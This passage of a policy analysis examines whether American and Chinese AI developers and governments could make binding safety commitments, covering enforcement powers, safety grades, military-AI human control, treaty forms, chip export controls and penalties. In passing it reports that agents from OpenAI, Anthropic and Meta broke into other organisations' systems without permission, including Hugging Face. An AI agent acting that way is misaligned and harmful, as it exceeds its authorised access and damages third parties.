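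Washington can stop a release about as quickly as Beijing can. But the legal tool Washington used controls who gets a model, not how a company trains one. China's Interim Measures leave a similar gap for models that a developer uses only in its own research. Beijing could close its gap with an informal order, but to close the American one, a president would probably need a new law or a very broad reading of an existing one.

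American companies can also sue. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption software, and a federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech. A developer could try a similar argument about a model's weights. But the first ruling in Bernstein's case took more than a year, while the ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A lawsuit is therefore a better defence against a lasting rule than against a sudden order, and an agreement with China would need lasting rules.

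The European Union has more explicit powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Small companies can therefore be fined a larger share of their turnover. The maximum fine is €600 million, or 3%, for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 7.5%, for one with a turnover of €200 million.

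The European Commission's powers cover American, European and Chinese developers. Neither Washington's nor Beijing's powers cover all three groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have taken no public position on the code. The Commission could still fine them or restrict the sale of their models, but neither it nor Beijing could recall weights that have already been published.

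The European Commission may also need the US government's help to examine the most capable models. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, people familiar with the matter told CNBC that when the Commission asked for access to Mythos, Anthropic replied that it needed the US government's permission. They also said that the US government opposed sharing the model with other governments.

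### One set of promises, signed in Seoul

Companies from both groups have accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers first adopted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Zhipu as the only Chinese company among the sixteen. MLex (2025) reported that several others had joined by February 2025, including the Chinese developer MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

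Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess severe risks and which ones it would find intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own threshold. This second promise still formally applies to the four American companies that weakened their separate pledges to pause.

As of December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, including nine of the eleven American companies, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation organisation METR. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published one. Nor had the American company Inflection AI, Mistral or an institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published something less complete.

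The gap between nine out of eleven and none out of three looks like a national difference, though three companies are too few to say much about the whole Chinese industry. The law may explain part of the gap. The big American developers expected rules in California and Europe that would require such documents, so publishing early took little extra effort. In China, regulators want to see a company's paperwork themselves, and its customers seldom ask for it.

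Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese developers since 2021 and found safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of the 31 had results at or before launch. The count includes years of older models, which helps explain why it looks so much worse than Concordia AI's finding that five of ten developers had published some results in the past year. Because SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, its data can't show how much better American ones do.

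### Grades for both groups

The AI Safety Index grades both groups on the same scale. For the July 2026 edition, seven independent experts reviewed 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and gave each company a letter grade in the areas the experts knew. The institute averaged each company's grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Developer | Home country | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework published |
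|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Zhipu (as Z.ai) | China | D- | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | No |

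The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the American developers differ by as much as two points, about twice the gap between the national averages. The Western companies outside the top three (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese ones.

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the experts found little to evaluate. But on current harms, which covers test performance and actual incidents, Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for the extreme risks of future systems.

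The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute says it often can't tell poor safety from poor transparency, and can't verify what companies report. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer its survey, so the experts had less information about four of the five lowest-graded companies. Some indicators suit Western companies better. One gives credit for reporting to a G7 scheme, and the institute notes beside the Chinese companies' blank entries that they aren't based in a G7 country. The experts did receive a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. According to NDTV, Mistral complained to AFP that the method doesn't suit a developer of open models.

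Small differences between the companies' overall scores are not meaningful. If one of five experts grading an area changed a D to a D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the whole gap between Zhipu and Alibaba. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it leaves out OpenAI's hacking incidents in July, its two pauses, and the safety measures that Zhipu, ByteDance and Moonshot took in the autumn. It also covers DeepSeek's V3.2 instead of the newer V4.

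The index is therefore good evidence that the three leading American developers disclose more about safety than any other developer, but weaker evidence that their models are safer.

### How each group might respond to the same rule

Suppose the United States and China agreed that every new frontier model must pass six weeks of outside testing before release, both made this law, and the EU adopted the same rule. The table gives likely responses, based on how the companies and their governments have behaved so far.

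| | American developers | Chinese developers | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of compliance | Months, or longer if a court suspends the rule | Days after a direct order, but slower under general guidance | Months, through the AI Act |
| What outsiders could see | Published reports, leaks and lawsuits, but closed models | Little inside the company, but often open models | Some official documents, and open models |
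| Room to lobby or sue | A great deal, in Congress, the states and the courts | Private talks with officials and work on technical standards | Lobbying in Paris and Brussels, and EU courts |
| Likely ways around it | Use the model internally, or call it a minor update | Use it internally, or launch abroad first | Call the release a research project |

American companies lobby by paying for campaigns and testifying in public, while Chinese companies help write the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba helped draft the mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content. A Chinese developer that disliked a testing rule would probably try to make the test easier while officials were still writing it, and foreigners might never find out.

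The two groups also differ in what outsiders can learn about them. Employees of American developers sign open letters, talk to newspapers and sue, so the public finds out a good deal about how the companies make decisions. Reuters reported that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. But outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models freely, while a foreign government has to ask for access to the best American models.

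### What nationality explains and what it doesn't

A developer's nationality largely determines who can give it orders and whether it can challenge them. Nationality also affects what a company tests, since Chinese regulators care more about forbidden political content than American ones do. It explains attitudes to risk less well. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. Zhipu still has not published a safety framework, so a leader's stated concern does not reliably predict a company's practice in either country.

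Capability probably explains more. The developers with the most capable models also do the most safety testing, partly because their models are the first that can find serious weaknesses in software or help with biology. Governments and customers also watch these developers more closely for the same reason. If capability is the main cause, Chinese developers will test more as their models improve, and the new measures at Zhipu and Moonshot would fit that pattern. xAI fits it less well, because it competes near the frontier and still received an F.

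Funding matters most for small developers, which have to take staff and chips for safety work from a small supply. A company that has enough money for thorough testing may still not want to do it. Alibaba Cloud and xAI scored below 1, although they belong to Alibaba and SpaceX, which are enormous companies.

Mistral, a French company, and the three Chinese companies in the index all publish their models' weights, and all four are in the bottom five. Open release lowers a developer's score on anything that depends on monitoring or withdrawing a model. But open models can also help defenders. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked, told the UN Security Council that his staff first tried to defend themselves with closed American models. Roytburg reported that the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model.

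Comparing nine companies can't properly separate these causes, because several of the causes occur together. All three Chinese developers in the index are open, short of chips and behind the frontier. The most informative case would be a closed Chinese developer with plenty of chips and one of the world's best models, but none exists yet.

### The case that they would respond alike

Anthropic's behavior gives good reason to think the two groups would respond alike. It scores higher than any other company in the index and its leaders often talk about catastrophe, yet it gave up its promise to pause alone when its rivals carried on. Competition also seems enough to explain, without appealing to nationality, why Huawei's Eric Xu thinks Chinese developers may need to speed up. Every American company that has said it might support a pause has made this conditional on well-funded rivals in several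 countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms.

Both groups also obey when a government gives an order and is prepared to enforce it. Under such orders, Anthropic withdrew its models from foreign users in June, and Didi stopped signing up customers in 2021. On this view, an AI diplomat should worry about whether a rule covers all the serious competitors and whether each government will enforce it, and very little about the character of Chinese or American companies.

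The record supports most of this argument, especially about voluntary promises, which American developers have backed away from under pressure and Chinese developers have rarely made specific enough to test. The argument is less convincing about the periods before a rule exists and after it takes effect. American companies can spend years and a great deal of money preventing a law, so Washington may find it harder than Beijing to keep its promises. Once both countries have a law, foreigners are more likely to hear about an American violation than a Chinese one.

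In the earlier example, a government kept its promise only if the other side had at least a one-in-three chance of catching it cheating. Suppose Chinese officials, helped by American newspapers and whistleblowers, would learn of 60% of American violations, while American officials would learn of only 25% of Chinese ones. Beijing would then gain by letting its developers cheat, even if they were no more careless than American ones. Washington could foresee this and refuse to sign. Testing open-weight models would narrow the detection gap for rules about release, but it would reveal almost nothing about how a developer had used a model before publishing it.

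## What would have to change for talks to produce binding commitments

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they discussed a rule on human involvement in military decisions. Such a rule should be easier to make binding than a limit on training or release, because the two presidents command the forces that would have to follow it and no developer would have to carry it out. Yet the only detailed public account of the rule comes from an interview Bessent gave the next day.

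### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start "without a human being involved". Frudd (2026) quotes all three versions in *Bessent*.

A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision differs from one that covers only major actions, or only the decision to start an operation. If a warship's defence system shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, it violates the first rule but not the second. If a general orders an offensive and lets software choose the targets for the next month, the third and narrowest rule permits it, because a human was involved in starting the operation.

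Chinese state media gave a more general account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi repeats his call to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention armed forces. The two presidents did approve a written text with Putin that day, but its four points, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by late November how the understanding on military AI would work.

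Unwritten promises are easy to dispute. According to Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China?*, American analysts often accuse Xi of breaking a pledge he made at the White House in 2015 not to militarise China's outposts in the South China Sea. Xi said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization", and Beijing has since called its installations there defensive. Without an agreed text, each side could keep insisting it was right.

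A text would also have to define "major" and "involved". A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid might kill nobody on the first day, and a swarm of 40 drones might sink one patrol boat. Either could start a war, but it is unclear whether either is a major military action. It is also unclear whether an officer is involved in a decision if he approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes, which leaves three seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which makes the definitions harder to write.

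A binding version might forbid any unit to attack another country's territory, ships or aircraft unless a named officer had seen the proposed targets, had time to reject them and approved them. Each government would turn this into an order to its forces and keep records of the approvals. The text would give each side the right to ask about a suspected breach and say what would happen if the answer was unsatisfactory. Both armies would dislike the record-keeping, because anyone who read the records could work out how quickly a force can fight. The commitment would also run against the Pentagon's current plans. On 30 September its head, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reported.

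Congress could bind American forces without waiting for China. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills on human accountability and judgement in the use of military AI, but neither has passed.

### The legal forms open to the two governments

| Form | What it takes in Washington | What it takes in Beijing | How a later government could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Consent of two-thirds of the senators voting | The State Council (the cabinet) negotiates, and the legislature's Standing Committee ratifies | Give the notice that the treaty requires |
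| Executive agreement | The president's signature, sometimes with a majority in both houses | Usually the State Council's approval | Give notice, which in Washington the president can usually do alone |
| Joint statement | The president's consent | Xi's consent | Stop observing it |
| Parallel national laws | An act of Congress | A law from the Standing Committee, or a State Council regulation | Repeal or amend the law |

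A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and so support from both parties. Kimmel thinks a treaty is unlikely in the near term. An executive agreement wouldn't need that vote, but it might still need Congress's approval. Under a 1961 law, the president can't promise a militarily significant limit on American forces or weapons without either a treaty or an act of Congress. Nixon therefore asked both houses to approve the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, an executive agreement. A binding version of the Shenzhen rule could fall under that law. A rule about testing commercial models probably would not, though lawyers could disagree about models that are good at cyberattacks.

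The formal steps are easier in Beijing, where the Standing Committee does not reject agreements that the party leadership wants, and the decision would be Xi's. But Americans would learn less from a quick ratification, because without a public debate they would not see which Chinese agencies opposed the agreement and might carry it out slowly.

Neither a treaty nor an executive agreement would be enough to fine an American developer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without becoming law that domestic courts enforce, so Congress would usually have to pass a statute as well. This is a good reason to start with parallel laws instead of a treaty. The two countries could each require six weeks of testing before release.

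If the United States and China each passed its own law, neither would owe the other anything, and either could repeal its law the following year. Congress could reduce this risk by making the American rule take effect only once the president certified that China was enforcing an equivalent one, and lapse if the president withdrew the certification. Developers that disliked the rule would then have a reason to persuade the president that China was cheating.

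Some observers think it is too early to worry about legal form. Samm Sacks told Associated Press before the Washington summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought it would be enough for the presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would give officials political room to work. That was a reasonable aim for one summit, but an acknowledgement would not set any requirements for developers to meet.

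### A shared view of the danger

The Brookings review of negotiations with China under Obama, Trump and Biden concludes that talks made progress when both leaders wanted progress, each side knew specifically what the other wanted, both stood to gain, and the officials in charge had real authority. The review does not list trust as a condition, and it points out that American and Chinese leaders have never had much of it. These conditions apply to any agreement, including one to buy soybeans. A binding limit on AI also requires both governments to believe that they would be worse off without it.

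Experts have moved further than governments in recognizing the most extreme risks of AI. Singer writes that this recognition is "no longer one-sided", citing the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

Bessent described the danger differently in the CNBC interview, where he blamed Chinese models for "any SI-based attack that you see". By then, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' systems without permission. If Washington thinks the danger is Chinese models and Beijing thinks it is American ones, both can sincerely say they fear AI, but each will want limits only on the other.

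Joint testing would be better evidence of agreement than another statement about human control. The two governments would meet this condition if they tested one leading American and one leading Chinese model by the same method, published the results, and each held back a model from its own country because of them.

### Leaders willing to accept limits

Trump's language about regulation softened between September and November, though not his language about the race.

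| Subject | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International rules | Rejected "a globalist scheme to control AI" | Opposed "any form of globalist regulation" |
| Rules for safety | Said that regulation would help China, and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" | Said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" |
| The competition | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | "whoever wins SI wins" |

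Trump made the November remark on moderate regulations in a Fox News interview. He said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. In Shenzhen, he also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

One word in the table is uncertain because VOA quoted Trump as opposing "globalist" regulation, while Bloomberg reported the word as "robust". If he opposes only globalist rules, he could still make a deal with Beijing alone, but if he opposes robust rules, he would presumably refuse any deal that cost American developers much. His condition about trillions of dollars also suggests he would refuse such a deal. Investors value the leading developers on the expectation that they will keep releasing better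 models, so even a short mandatory delay could lower share prices.

Xi has been more consistent, but nobody has tested him. He can call for human control at every meeting without holding back Chinese developers, because Washington has not proposed a limit that would apply equally to both countries. If Washington proposed one, he would have to either accept a delay for companies that are trying to catch up or explain why human control did not require one.

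The presidents' next chance was the Miami summit, which Сега's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, still described in early December as planned. The sign of a binding commitment there, as opposed to another promise of guardrails, would be a text approved by both presidents that contains a number, such as days of testing or a maximum size for a training run, and that delays at least one model from each country.

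### Power at home to bind companies

Beijing could stop a named company with an order, and Washington can quickly restrict who gets a model. Yet neither government has a standing rule that covers what a developer does with a new model inside its own laboratory. The White House accord of September covers training, but nobody can enforce it.

The new chip rule shows how an American president might try to close such a gap without Congress, and what could go wrong. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), used to advise companies that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, because the customer receives no goods. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, the rule of 16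 November appears to claim much of that authority under existing law. A company that sued could argue that BIS's support for the bill suggests existing law doesn't give it that authority.

An agreement with China that rested on a similar reading of an old statute would be open to the same challenge. A court could suspend the American half of the bargain while Chinese companies were still complying with theirs, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

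Some members of Congress want to go much further than the president. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that the top priority should be to rein in the frontier laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. A Congress that agreed with her could give negotiators the power they lack, though Trump could veto the bill. The two countries would meet this condition if the United States passed a statute letting an agency halt a training run or delay the internal use of a new model, and China adopted a regulation allowing the same before a company applies to launch anything. Both laws would also have to hold up the first time they were used against a large company.

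### A settled place for export controls

American officials, including Greer, say that chips and AI safety are separate subjects. After Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. Beijing has never accepted the separation. The governments could settle the disagreement either by keeping chips out of the AI talks and both sticking to that, or by openly trading chips for safety.

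In such a trade, Washington would ease the controls and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer, who would reject any such deal, thinks managing the most extreme risks is already in both countries' interest. If so, Washington doesn't need to make concessions to secure it. A commentator in The Korea Times agrees that the talks should stay separate from the economic contest, writing that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". A trade would also give Beijing a reason to withhold cooperation it might have offered anyway. The bargain would be unequal too, because China could abandon a safety measure in a day and still keep the chips it had bought.

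There is still a case for trading access to chips for limits on dangerous models. Washington already allows some chip sales in return for money. In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. FDD, a Washington think tank, opposes the sales, and its *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the policy "pay-to-play". If a share of the revenue is enough to justify a licence, it is hard to see why a verifiable limit on dangerous models would not be.

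Singer's argument is also stronger for some agreements than for others. China has its own reasons to compare testing methods or keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so Washington shouldn't have to offer concessions to get its cooperation on these. A limit on the pace of development would require China to give up some of its chance to catch up, so China would probably want something in return.

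Washington could license the chips in instalments, for example 20,000 every three months, for as long as inspectors could confirm that Chinese developers were observing a limit. If Beijing stopped complying after a year, it would keep 80,000 chips but lose all later deliveries. If Washington had sold all 80,000 at the start, Beijing would lose nothing by stopping. Instalments don't remove the risk, since 80,000 chips would be more than enough for two of the 10^26-operation training runs described earlier. China also may not want the chips on offer. The Straits Times reported that Bessent told CNBC there was a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 because China was building its own supply.

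Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein would have the United States offer to drop the threat of throttling instead of offering chips, so that it could take back anything it conceded.

The rule of 16 November looks like throttling without an offer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power at one site or across linked sites. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unlinked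 sites, but would struggle to train a frontier model that way. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent heads the Treasury and also leads the AI dialogue. A Chinese negotiator will find it hard to believe that Bessent can keep the dialogue separate from the newest restriction on China's computing power.

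Still, the rule did not stop the presidents from meeting. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the two countries had to manage their differences over it and that Washington should take concrete steps to address the problem. His remarks were both a complaint and an invitation to negotiate. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The Straits Times reported that the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January. He Lifeng will therefore be discussing tariffs with Bessent while Chinese companies are losing access to chips abroad.

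The rule might help a later agreement in one respect. BIS expects exporters to obtain records showing whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own a data centre's customers, and inspectors checking a limit on computing power would need the same information.

The role of export controls in the talks would be settled if Washington issued another chip rule and the next session of the AI dialogue still took place on its agreed date, with chips off the agenda. It would also be settled if the two governments published a schedule tying particular licences to particular safety commitments, but neither has said anything since Shenzhen to suggest that they will.

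### A price for breach

In September 2015, Xi and Obama promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but the promise did not cover spying for national security. A stolen jet engine design could help an aircraft manufacturer or an air force, so whether the theft broke the promise depended on the thief's purpose.

Some evidence suggests that theft fell. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep drop in successful intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the army and its intelligence units at about the same time, so the promise was at most one of several causes. FireEye could also count only detected intrusions, so hackers becoming more careful would have produced a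 similar decline.

The evidence of a later rise comes mainly from the US government. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. The next month prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Beijing denied the accusations. American officials had an interest in making them, since Trump justified his trade war with China partly by the theft of technology, but they gave detailed evidence in the indictment.

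The threat of sanctions probably mattered more than the wording. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions over hacking, and they held off after he made the promise. By late 2018 Trump had put tariffs on about half of China's exports to the United States for many reasons besides hacking, so Chinese officials had little reason to think he would lift them if the hacking stopped.

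A written penalty is not enough either. In the Phase One trade agreement of 2020, China agreed to raise its purchases of American goods and services by at least $200 billion above 2017 levels. China missed its targets, and although the agreement allowed the injured side to retaliate, Washington imposed no penalty for the shortfall at the time. Retaliation would also have hurt American importers.

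In the earlier example, a government that faced a one-in-four chance of detection cheated because it expected 3.25 points from cheating and 3 from keeping its promise. If exposure also brought a penalty of more than one point, through lost trade or sanctions, the government would do better to keep its promise. With only a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed seven points, which is more than anyone in the example could win. Severe punishment therefore can't easily make up for weak verification.

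Nothing agreed in the 2026 talks carries a penalty for a breach. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the three-way declaration in Shenzhen, and the same is true of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI. A first step would be a clause that suspended listed tariff cuts or chip licences within, say, 30 days of an established breach. There would be stronger evidence that the commitments were binding if a government used the clause over a small violation and the agreement continued afterwards.

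### Survival through a crisis or a change of government

China broke off military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States on 5 August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and suspended cooperation on drugs, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Washington cared about all of these subjects, which otherwise had little in common. Climate talks resumed after Biden met Xi that November, but the military and counternarcotics channels stayed closed until the two presidents met again at Woodside a year later.

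Trade talks were not on the list. China kept the contacts it needed, which supports the decision to place the AI dialogue under Bessent and He. But Beijing may see a dialogue about incidents or testing as a favour to the Americans, and could still drop it before other parts of their talks.

A binding commitment would have the advantage of staying in force when officials stop meeting. If both countries had written a six-week testing period into law, Chinese and American regulators would keep applying it during a quarrel over Taiwan. The governments could also require notice before either withdrew. The 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty required six months, and Trump gave that notice before leaving it in 2019. With China perhaps eight months behind in AI, six months' warning would be valuable to whichever side wanted to stay in.

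Changes of government have damaged talks as much as crises have. In Obama's last years the two countries had about 100 official channels for discussion, according to the Brookings review. Trump's first administration dismantled most of them, and by its end the two governments had almost no regular contact beyond embassies and occasional military talks. His second administration let Biden's AI dialogue lapse. Democrats could let Trump's lapse too, especially if they came to see it as a favour to Xi.

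The present arrangement depends heavily on a few people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while they were both in power, according to The Straits Times. Trump's term ends in January 2029. He Lifeng will be 72 when the Communist Party holds its next congress in late 2027, past the usual retirement age for senior officials. The dialogue will have passed an early test if He Lifeng's successor takes it over without a gap, and a harder one if it meets on schedule after a large American arms sale to Taiwan. A binding commitment would pass its test if Trump's successor kept enforcing the American side of it against American companies.
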